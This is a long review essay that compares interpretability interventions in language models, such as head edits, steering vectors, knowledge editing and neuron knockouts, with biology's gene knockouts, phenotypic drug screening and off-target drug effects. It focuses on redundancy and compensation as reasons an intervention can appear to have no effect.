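| 1 at random, 24 tried | Not reported | 5 of the 24 as good as fine-tuning |

The most striking result is that five heads were each enough on their own, even though none had an accurate probe. Success with sixteen heads is easier to explain, because that many might give training enough freedom to produce almost any behavior. The formula makes the single-head result a little less surprising, because $a$ can read all 32 heads in the layer. A "single-head" edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on information from the other 31.

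The experiment shows that a successful edit at one site doesn't show that the behavior is located there. Editing any of several unrelated heads can work equally well, just as separate groups of neurons can sometimes have the same effect. To support a claim about location, researchers would at least have to optimize edits at random sites as carefully as the edit at the proposed site.

Location may still matter to a developer. The chosen heads worked much better than random ones for simple vectors, which most developers use. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly found that the choice of heads mattered more for difference in means than for trained edits. Location might also limit off-target effects, since two edits that make a model equally truthful could damage its other abilities by very different amounts. Wang and Veitch checked that answers stayed informative, but they didn't test abilities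 such as arithmetic or coding. They also chose heads by probe accuracy instead of a causal test. A causal ranking might have found better heads, although random heads already matched fine-tuning, which leaves little room for improvement on this measure.

### A clear location that is hard to steer

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, extended the question to steering in larger models. They studied cases where a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign partway through an otherwise correct calculation. For five models and two kinds of problem, they measured how strongly each layer pushed toward the sign the model wrote. The push nearly always peaked in the last quarter of the network.

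Subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream at the point of the error changed 13 of 14 new integration errors in which Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus. In Phi-4, where the location was just as clear, the same method changed as few as 4% of errors. Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers and favors its chosen sign by a much larger margin.

The location measure records what each layer contributes without intervening on the model, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about relying on such measurements. Even where steering worked, the direction controlled which sign the model wrote, not whether that sign was correct. Subtracting the direction also made the model get some answers wrong that had correctly included a minus sign.

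### Editing facts in diffusion language models

Causal tracing has been better at predicting where edits succeed in some recent work. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, they ranked groups of four adjacent layers by tracing effect and by how well edits there worked. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

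Despite the low figure for Dream, edits worked well in the layers that tracing highlighted, though they also worked in many later ones. The best four layers to edit were the same in both models, layers 4 to 7. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts one at a time. The two studies are therefore compatible, because tracing may identify a good region for facts in general without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

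Even the average tracing effect is sometimes a misleading guide to where to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller model, the effect peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 62% of the time at that token and 91% at the last one.

An edit can also fail at a well-chosen site. When the new answer was four tokens long, edits in LLaDA succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 89% in a similar left-to-right model. Park and Jo had optimized each edit with the whole answer blank, but LLaDA has to finish answers that are already partly filled in. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization, success rose to 73%, even though they edited the same layers.

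### Editing agents that ask too many questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies something closer to a disposition, the tendency of agents (models that carry out tasks) to ask for clarification they don't need. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, even though there is only one. Of 13 candidate model families, five were suitable because they asked needless questions but also sometimes acted directly on clear requests.

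Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question, then shifted the activation along the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt. At the best layer, a strong push, well past the average activation for acting, turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the family. A push only as far as that average changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four families and 75% in the fifth. Random directions changed at most one decision, but they were tested only at this milder strength.

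The causal test also helped rule out one place for a developer to intervene, the model's sense of whether a request is ambiguous. In four of the families, the model already correctly represented the request as clear, even when it asked a question. In the two where the researchers altered this representation, almost no decisions changed.

After finding a causal site in every family, they tried to make the correction permanent by fine-tuning. They trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, changing only a band of layers around the site in one and all layers in the other. A model passed if it needed at least 50% fewer interventions from a simulated supervisor, reduced the overall burden of supervision by a similar amount, kept its general abilities, and still asked nearly all of its useful questions.

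| Model | Causal band only: runs passed | All layers: runs passed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: lost 11 to 14 of about 100 useful questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Band: never asked again |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: lost 12 to 15 useful questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Band: lost 51 to 92 useful questions |
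| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: supervision cost fell too little in two runs |

Editing only the causal band passed in 4 of 13 runs, compared with 9 of 13 for editing all layers. The band did clearly better in Qwen, but a developer couldn't have predicted this exception. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting where the band would work, but both failed on new models. One rule was based on how closely the asking direction aligned with a direction for response style, and the other on the depth of the causal site.

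The comparison confounds location with size, because a band has fewer weights to train than the whole model. Size seems to matter a great deal in Gemma. With 3 layers, training couldn't fit the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, the model learned never to ask, and it learned to ask only when necessary once the band covered 18 of its 26 layers. A fairer test of location would compare the causal band with other bands of the same size.

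A small trial of an intervention may be a better guide than location. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast when steering would change an answer without harming related knowledge or general abilities. Measures of how clearly the activations separated the right answer from a wrong one added little to the forecasts. The model's response to very weak steering was much more informative about the effects of stronger steering. In three small models, forecasts that used this response ranked a success above a failure about 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But steering rarely changed the answer without doing other harm. In the main experiment, the best kind of direction did so in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

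### Different vectors, similar circuits

A behavior-derived vector might act through the model's own mechanism, even though nobody looked for that mechanism when building the vector. Circuit-derived and behavior-derived interventions would then often change the same thing.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, examined how steering vectors for refusal produce their effect. In each of two small models, they compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors from different training methods, all applied at the same layer. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues then used attribution patching to find the connections that carried each vector's effect, comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same text.

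About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of another vector's effect, while a random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10%.

Two vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect because later layers may respond to only a small part of each vector. For example, the made-up vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.10, but they have the same effect if later layers use only the first number. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this explanation, because the entries that mattered most in each vector overlapped more than chance would predict. The vectors also worked mainly by changing what attention heads pass along. Preventing the heads from changing which tokens they attend to weakened steering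 by only about 9%.

The low cosine similarities are therefore weak evidence that two vectors work differently. However, the study covers one behavior and one layer in each model. Without a vector for an unrelated behavior, it is hard to tell how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal and how much would carry any vector added at that layer. The circuits also describe a steered model, which may use different connections when it refuses without steering.

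### Changing the answer or changing the computation

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, address that last problem with a task whose internal steps are known. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the models' internal representation of this bit without changing the written text.

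If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new state. In two versions of the task, it did so 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the result changed to match. So the edit changed a value that the model later uses, instead of just making one answer more likely.

They then tested function vectors on two ordinary word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt contained scrambled examples, and they tested whether the vector restored the right answer. As a reference, they patched activations from a prompt with correct examples into the final token, from the steered layer onward. The table gives each intervention's effect as a fraction of the reference effect.

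| Intervention at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled down to the natural difference between prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The function vectors worked only because they were so large, 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The activation that the model produces on a correct prompt did almost nothing when patched into one layer, perhaps because later layers could still attend to the scrambled examples. When Shih and colleagues added the vector and subtracted it soon afterward, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model hadn't quickly converted it into a lasting state of its own. They tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and other settings might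 look more natural.

This evidence doesn't favor either circuit-derived or behavior-derived interventions. Function vectors are circuit-derived, yet here they didn't reproduce the model's natural activations. The edit that did change the computation used directions built from differences between averages. It differed in that Shih and colleagues could check whether it had changed the model's state, because they knew what the model should do next if it had.

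They also tried other directions, scaled to the same length as the function vector. In Llama, none worked nearly as well, including the average difference between correct and scrambled prompts. In Qwen, that average difference and a function vector for a different task both worked slightly better than the intended function vector. The intended vector's success in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that its direction was the right one.

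## What biology learned from gene knockouts and phenotypic screening

Biologists have for about forty years faced a similar choice between phenotypic screening and target-based discovery. Geneticists often knock out a gene and see no apparent change. All of these methods have led biologists into expensive mistakes, which they now have fairly good ways to catch.

### Two ways to find a drug

A phenotype is an observable trait of a cell or organism, such as how fast it grows. In a phenotypic screen, researchers choose a trait to measure in cells or animals that reproduce part of a disease. They test many compounds, keep the ones that shift the trait in the right direction, and discard any that do so only by poisoning the cells. Chemists then modify the best ones to make them stronger and safer. The search for the molecule the drug acts on may come early, late or not at all. *Phenotypic Screening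 in C. elegans as a Tool for the Discovery* describes an early example, in which Paul Ehrlich's group tested 900 compounds on rabbits with syphilis. One of them became Salvarsan, which doctors began using widely in 1910.

*Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022) describes a modern example, the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir. Its discoverers looked for compounds that reduced the copying of a replicon, a piece of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside human cells. The drug turned out to act on NS5A, a protein the virus needs to copy itself. NS5A has no known activity as an enzyme, so a team that started by choosing a target protein would have had no reaction to measure and little reason to pick it. Combinations that include drugs that act on NS5A now clear the virus in more than 90% of patients.

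Target-based discovery starts with evidence that a particular molecule drives a disease. Researchers produce that molecule, often in isolation, and look for compounds that block or activate it. They test the best compounds in cells, then in animals, and finally in people.

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, came from this kind of work. In 1960, researchers found an abnormal chromosome in patients' white blood cells. By 1973 they knew it came from a swap between chromosomes 9 and 22, and in 1985 they found that the swap fuses two genes into one. The fused gene makes an overactive enzyme, BCR-ABL, which drives the cells to multiply. Chemists developed imatinib to block that enzyme, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2001. But Vincent and colleagues point out that imatinib also blocks at least two other enzymes, which probably helps it work against several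 other cancers.

A compound that blocks an isolated protein may do nothing in a living cell, perhaps because it can't get in. Phenotypic screening finds compounds that already work in cells, but nobody yet knows how, which makes it harder to improve them or predict their side effects. Tests on cells in a dish also can't show whether a compound harms other organs, so some researchers screen whole animals. *Zebrafish small molecule screens* (Williams and Hong, 2016) describes a search through 3,000 compounds for ones that protect the heart from doxorubicin, a cancer drug. Two protected the hearts of zebrafish without weakening doxorubicin's effect on cancer.

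### Which way finds more new medicines

By the 1990s, most of the drug industry had switched to target-based discovery. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. It surprised many people by crediting 28 of the 75 first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way, to phenotypic screening and only 17 to target-based discovery. Three years later, scientists at the drug company Novartis extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

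| | Swinney and Anthony | Novartis scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Approval years | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics | 25, in a category of their own | 33, counted as target-based |
| Drugs found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic screening | 33, of which 8 called phenotypic screening |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

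Much of the gap comes from biologics, which are antibodies and other large proteins. The Novartis scientists counted nearly all of them as target-based, because researchers usually design an antibody to bind a protein they have already chosen. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, they would have counted 42 of the 75 drugs as target-based. Neither choice is wrong, because biologics are relevant to whether choosing a target is a good idea in general, but less relevant to a chemist deciding how to screen small molecules. The choice would matter even more in a count of recent drugs, because antibodies became much more common among first-in-class drugs after 2014 (Okuyama, 2023, *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*).

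The two teams also defined phenotypic screening differently. A broad definition, like the one in *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* (2014), includes any preclinical test in a physiological system. The Novartis scientists counted only tests of many compounds, mostly chosen at random, with no target in mind. Their definition excluded 25 drugs that chemists had developed from a substance with known effects. One of these is varenicline, which helps people stop smoking and is based on cytisine, a plant compound that researchers have known since 1912 to act like nicotine.

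Only two of Swinney and Anthony's 28 drugs, sirolimus and daptomycin, meet the stricter definition. Five of the others aren't among the 113, because the teams also disagreed about what counts as first-in-class. Fulvestrant, for example, acts on the estrogen receptor, as older breast cancer drugs do, but it makes cells destroy the receptor. Swinney and Anthony counted this as a new mechanism, whereas the Novartis scientists required a new target or pathway. The stricter definition explains why the number of drugs credited to phenotypic screening fell to eight, but not why the number of target-based drugs rose, since the excluded drugs went into a separate category.

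The longer period explains more of that rise. Counting only small molecules, and treating every discovery made without a target as phenotypic, the first analysis has 28 phenotypic discoveries and 17 target-based ones, while the second has 32 and 45. In the Novartis data, the median time from the first publication of the underlying idea or compound to approval was 22 years, and all but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, when working from targets first became practical. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay and saw little sign of it in their data, but ten years of approvals is a short period in which to detect a two-decade delay.

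A more basic problem is that both analyses count only successes. A fair comparison of the two methods would also require the number of projects that used each one and their cost. Swinney and Anthony's result is more impressive if, as they say, the industry was putting most of its effort into target-based projects at the time.

Failed drug screens are rarely counted, but one count exists for antibiotics. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* (Boyd, Teng and Frei, 2021) reports that GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 target-based screens for antibiotics between 1995 and 2001, each on at least 260,000 compounds. Only five produced a compound worth developing, and none of those compounds reached clinical trials. One likely reason is that many compounds that block a bacterial protein in a test tube can't get into live bacteria, or the bacteria pump them out again. Target-based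 screening has worked better for cancer drugs. The paper cites a count in which it produced 31 of the 48 first-in-class cancer drugs approved between 1999 and 2013. Of those 31, 21 block kinases, the family of enzymes that includes BCR-ABL.

More recent assessments still disagree. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that the target-based approach is inefficient. The review covers far more evidence than either earlier count, but for most of that period nobody could have worked from a molecular target, so older drugs are bound to favor the alternative. Vincent and colleagues recommend phenotypic screening when researchers have no good target or want a drug that works in a new way. They also caution that many of its famous successes came from work in animals or patients, or from luck, whereas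 companies now mostly screen cells. Their advice seems sensible, and it makes the choice depend on how well researchers understand the disease. Starting from the target can work very well when there is strong evidence for a cause, as there was with BCR-ABL.

### Why deleting a gene often changes little

Target-based discovery depends on knowing which molecules matter, and an obvious way to find out is to remove them one at a time. Biologists have done this most thoroughly in baker's yeast. Giaever and colleagues (2002) deleted nearly all of its roughly 6,000 genes, one per strain, and found that only about 19% were essential for growth in a rich laboratory medium.

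Some gene deletions have no visible effect, partly because many genes have duplicates. Genes are sometimes copied during evolution, and the two copies may go on doing similar work. Gu and colleagues (2003) found that deleting a yeast gene with a duplicate was lethal about 12% of the time, compared with 29% for a gene without one. They estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

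Duplicate genes can also be useful in medicine. Infants with the most severe common form of spinal muscular atrophy lack a working *SMN1* gene, which motor neurons need. Humans have a nearly identical gene, *SMN2*, but cells usually leave out one segment when they process its RNA (the copy of a gene that cells use to make protein), so most of the resulting protein is unstable. Vincent and colleagues describe how two groups independently screened for compounds that make cells include the missing segment. This work led to risdiplam, which the FDA approved in 2020. The researchers knew from the start which gene they wanted to affect but not what the drug would bind to, so the project had elements of both approaches.

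A cell may also have two ways to do the same job. Yeast can make its own amino acids or absorb them from its surroundings, so deleting a gene for making one is harmless until the researcher removes that amino acid from the medium. Whether a deletion appears harmless therefore depends on the test conditions. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) grew yeast deletion strains under more than 1,000 chemical and environmental conditions and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them, including most of those that had seemed harmless in the standard medium.

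To find genes that cover for each other, biologists delete two at once. Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the growth of the two single mutants as a fraction of normal growth, and let $f_{ab}$ be the growth of the double mutant. If the two deletions act independently, their effects should multiply, so the interaction is

$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a f_b$$

Suppose one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 of the normal rate and the other reduces it to 0.8. The double mutant should grow at 0.72 of the normal rate. If it grows at only 0.3, the interaction is −0.42, which suggests that each gene was partly making up for the loss of the other. If the double mutant dies although both single mutants live, geneticists call the pair synthetic lethal.

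Costanzo and colleagues (2016) made more than 23 million yeast double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions like this one, or roughly one in 40. They also found about 350,000 positive interactions, in which the double mutant grew better than expected. Most pairs therefore behave as if the two genes were independent, and a researcher who deletes a second gene at random will usually miss the backup.

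Human cells have such pairs too. Parrish and colleagues (2021) disabled more than 2,000 related genes in pairs and found that about 12% of the pairs were synthetic lethal in at least one of two cell types. Some cancer drugs exploit the same effect. Tumor cells without working *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* genes have lost one way of repairing DNA. Drugs that block PARP, an enzyme involved in other repairs, kill these cells much more readily than cells that can still repair DNA that way.

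Backup of this kind can make a good target look useless, so a knockout with no effect is weak evidence that a gene does nothing. Similarly, removing one of six interchangeable neurons from a language model can make all six look unimportant. Backup can also weaken a drug. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* (Vasaikar, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) suggests this as a reason why drugs aimed at a single target often have less effect than their designers expect, and recommends partly blocking several targets at once.

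### A fish that compensated for its missing gene

In the cases above, the backup existed before the deletion. Cells can also compensate for a mutation by increasing the expression of other genes. Rossi and colleagues (2015) found a clear example in zebrafish while studying *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels.

Zebrafish researchers had two main ways to study a gene. They could mutate it permanently, which is called a knockout if no working protein remains. They could also inject an embryo with a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that attaches to the gene's RNA and stops the cell from making protein from it. This is called a knockdown because it reduces the protein without changing the gene. Embryos injected with the *egfl7* morpholino had severe blood vessel defects, while embryos with a mutated *egfl7* gene had no obvious defects.

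Morpholinos can attach to the wrong RNA, so many biologists would have blamed the morpholino. Kok and colleagues had reported earlier that year that about 80% of published morpholino effects did not appear in the corresponding mutants. Rossi and colleagues tested whether the morpholino was damaging blood vessels through some other gene by injecting it into fish that already had the *egfl7* mutation. If it was, it should have harmed these fish as much as their normal siblings. It harmed them less, so most of its effect came from blocking *egfl7*.

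The team then compared proteins and RNA in the two kinds of embryo and found higher levels of several related molecules, including proteins called emilins, in the mutants but not in the embryos with the morpholino. Adding emilin RNA to embryos with the morpholino partly repaired their blood vessels. The team also used CRISPR interference, which blocks a gene's activity without changing its DNA. Like the morpholino, it damaged the vessels and did not raise emilin levels. The mutants had apparently adapted to the loss of *egfl7*, so the knockdown gave a better picture of what the gene normally does.

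The cause seems to be the damaged RNA itself. Many mutations introduce an early stop signal into a gene's RNA, and cells tend to destroy such RNA. In 2019, El-Brolosy and colleagues studied several genes in zebrafish and mouse cells, comparing mutations that produced damaged RNA with mutations that produced none. Only the damaged RNA raised the activity of genes with similar sequences, and the mutants that made no RNA had more severe defects. Ma and colleagues independently found that RNA with an early stop signal triggers this response, although the two teams disagreed about which parts of the cell's RNA-disposal machinery it requires.

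The effect of losing a gene can therefore depend on how the researcher disables it. Removing the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that switches it on, may reveal a function that stays hidden after a small mutation. This kind of compensation helps only if a related gene can do the missing gene's job. The 80% figure from Kok and colleagues probably reflects both compensation and faulty morpholinos, in unknown proportions.

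### Cutting the wrong gene and hitting the wrong protein

CRISPR gene editing, which has largely replaced older ways of making knockouts, can also cut DNA at unintended sites. A guide RNA leads an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA about 20 letters long. The enzyme cuts there, and the cell often makes an error repairing the cut, which disables the gene. But the enzyme can cut even where the match is imperfect. Fu and colleagues (2013) found cuts at sites that differed from the intended one by as many as five letters, and some of these sites mutated at least as often as the intended one. Tsai and colleagues (2015) searched the whole genome for unintended cuts by 13 guides and found anywhere from none to more than 150 per guide.

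Cutting a cell's DNA can slow its growth even when the cut is in a harmless place, because cells often stop dividing while they repair their DNA. Researchers who compare edited cells only with untouched ones may mistake this slowdown for an effect of losing the gene.

Drugs can go wrong in a similar way. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2017) examined MELK, an enzyme that many tumors make in large amounts. More than a dozen papers had reported that blocking MELK stopped cancer cells from multiplying. Most had used RNA interference, a knockdown method that makes cells destroy a chosen RNA. Four clinical trials were testing OTS167, a drug designed to block MELK.

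Lin and colleagues disabled the gene MELK in three cancer cell lines, using seven guides. In melanoma cells, the average doubling time was 16.8 hours with MELK disabled and 16.9 hours with control guides that cut a harmless site. The cells could have adapted while the researchers were growing enough of them to test, so the researchers also mixed edited and unedited cells in 13 cell lines and tracked the proportions from the start. Guides against two genes that cells need for copying DNA made the edited cells up to 100 times rarer. Guides against MELK never made them more than 2.5 times rarer, and the control guides often had about as large an effect. Tracking the cells from the start should have caught slow adaptation, though it might have missed compensation that begins as soon as damaged RNA appears.

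Tests of the drug itself provided stronger evidence. In one line of breast cancer cells, OTS167 halved growth at an average concentration of 10 nanomolar when MELK was intact and 11 nanomolar when it was disabled. Even if the cells had adapted to losing MELK, the drug evidently didn't need MELK to slow their growth.

The *egfl7* and MELK cases look alike at first, because in both a knockdown had a large effect and a knockout had almost none. Applying the blocking agent to cells or animals without the working gene separates them:

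| | *egfl7* in zebrafish | MELK in cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Knockdown | Severe defects in blood vessels | Cells stop multiplying |
| Knockout | No obvious defects | No change in growth |
| Blocking agent applied after knockout | Morpholino has less effect | OTS167 has the same effect |
| Best explanation | Mutants compensate | The drug acts on something else |

The last test shows that the drug misses its supposed target, but it doesn't directly explain the earlier knockdown results. Lin and colleagues suspect those results were also off-target effects, because RNA interference often destroys the wrong RNA.

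The same laboratory then applied this approach to more drugs. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) disabled the supposed targets of a set of cancer drugs in various stages of clinical testing. The cells grew without those proteins, and every drug worked as well as before. The Hospitalist puts the number of drugs at ten and reports the researchers' caution that long-established cell lines may not behave like tumors in patients. The study shows that drugs can reach patients without anyone noticing that they don't work through their supposed targets, but ten drugs selected by the team can't establish how common this is across cancer medicine.

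A drug may still be useful when its target has been misidentified. One of the ten, OTS964, is a potent inhibitor of CDK11, a protein that many cancer cells need. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* (2026) reports that OTS964 slowed the growth of a rare kidney cancer in cell cultures and helped mice with these tumors live longer. But the mistake can damage a trial, because doctors may choose patients by a protein unrelated to how the drug works. One of the OTS167 trials included patients with triple-negative breast cancer, a type that tends to have high levels of MELK.

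### The controls biologists adopted

The most direct check on a knockout or knockdown is a rescue experiment, in which researchers restore the missing gene in a form that their guide or morpholino can't recognize. If the cell recovers, losing that gene probably caused the effect; otherwise, they may have damaged something else. A rescue can mislead when the restored gene is much more active than the original, so researchers try to match the original's normal activity. The emilin experiment in zebrafish was a variation, since it supplied a possible substitute instead of the missing gene.

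Biologists also repeat the experiment with independent reagents. Two guides that target different parts of one gene usually cause different unintended cuts. If each had a 10% chance of causing a particular false effect, and their errors were independent, the chance that both would cause it would be 1%. Their errors aren't independent if cutting DNA anywhere causes the effect, so researchers also need control guides that cut somewhere harmless. Agreement between unrelated methods is stronger evidence. Rossi and colleagues saw similar damage with a morpholino, which acts on RNA, and with CRISPR interference, which acts at the gene, and the two are unlikely to share off-target effects.

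An experiment that finds no effect also needs a positive control. Lin and colleagues' null result for MELK is convincing partly because the same method easily detected the loss of genes that cells need. Without that control, they could not have told whether MELK was dispensable or the experiment had failed.

When researchers suspect a backup gene, they can make a double knockout. Choosing the pair is difficult because 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs. Biologists usually start with genes that have similar sequences, or with genes that become more active after the first knockout. The zebrafish work added the precaution of comparing an ordinary mutation with one that prevents the gene from making RNA. In guidelines published in 2017, Stainier and colleagues recommended testing a morpholino in mutants that lack the target gene, as Rossi and colleagues had done.

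Researchers can look for the target of a drug from a phenotypic screen after they find its effect. One good method is to grow cells with the drug until a few become resistant, then look for mutations that the survivors share. Lin and colleagues found the real target of OTS964 this way. Every resistant line had a mutation in CDK11. Because resistant cells can also pick up mutations unrelated to the drug, they put the CDK11 mutations into fresh cells, which became resistant too. The *OTS964* page of the Chemical Probes Portal, where experts review compounds for use in research, now lists the drug as a CDK11 inhibitor.

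Chemists can also make an inactive version of a compound, with almost the same structure but without the wanted effect. Vincent and colleagues describe a cystic fibrosis project in which a promising compound was severely toxic to animals. Animals tolerated similar levels of a closely related compound that didn't work against the disease. The toxicity therefore probably came from the mechanism that made the first compound effective. Redesigning the molecule was unlikely to remove it, so the team ended work on that series of compounds.

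Identifying a drug's target doesn't always explain how the drug works. In another project that Vincent and colleagues describe, researchers were looking for compounds that make cells release less PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol. They found one that acts on the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make every protein. The target alone would have been a reason to drop the compound, because blocking the ribosome in general would be dangerous. But when the researchers measured the cell's other proteins, they found that the compound unexpectedly had little effect on most of them. It stalls the ribosome by attaching to it and to the partly built PCSK9 protein together.

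## How redundancy and compensation blunt interventions in models

An intervention that removes a component may hardly change a behavior, even when that component is a real cause of it. Other components may already have been doing the same job (redundancy), or their contributions may change once the component is gone (compensation). Either way, the component looks less important than it is.

### Two components that do the same job

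Suppose components A and B each detect that the user has stated an opinion, and a later layer makes the answer sycophantic if either of them is active. With invented sycophancy scores from 0 to 10, knockouts give these results:

| Removed | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| A and B | 0 |

Knocking out A or B alone has zero effect, so a developer who ranked components this way would put both at the bottom of the list and look for the cause elsewhere. The faithfulness test keeps a circuit and removes everything else. A alone scores 10 on this test, so the developer may conclude that A is the whole circuit, switch it off, and see no change.

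*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test called completeness, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their scores. If the proposed circuit is A alone, removing A leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the full model with a score of 10. The gap shows that the circuit is missing components.

They applied this test to a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The full model scored the right name an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that gap. The circuit also looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst subsets to remove, they found some that made the circuit's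 gap differ from the full model's by up to 3.09. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) later found two circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 4.1%. Both were perfectly accurate, so a developer who had found one would have had little reason to look for the other.

### Small groups of neurons

The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favor vowels after "an" are a real case of redundancy, though less symmetrical than A and B. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all other neurons in the same layers switched off. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from normal.

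| Neurons left in place | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the group's function alone, yet removing it makes almost no difference while the other five are present. By contrast, in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A developer therefore has to test each group, because its size is a poor guide to how redundant it is.

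In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment, testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for each question. In the first task, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions.

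When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and probably no information about any particular country. By the usual standards, though, the zeroing result makes the group look like it helps the model recall capitals. Single knockouts can therefore miss components that matter, and a group knockout can make neurons look relevant to a question when they aren't.

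The second task used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is and patched them into the two-step question. This made the intermediate answer score higher than the right one in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Random neurons never did this. A few neurons were often enough, and subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

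| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Changing either subset is enough to change the answer here, which is almost the reverse of the example with A and B, where changing either component did nothing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has duplicate mechanisms. For example, if the right answer leads by 2 points and each of the 12 neurons can shift the balance by 1, any three neurons will change the answer, so the 12 contain four separate groups that can each change it.

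Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's lead was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. However, Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results. As with the optimized edits at random heads, a successful edit to one group of neurons is weak evidence that the behavior depends on that group alone.

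These models have only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz tested at most 11 two-step questions on each. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the models' scores and did not check that each subset changed the answer the model would write.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered compensation by accident. In the last step of their circuit, three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" into the answer. To check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, they knocked out all three at once. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

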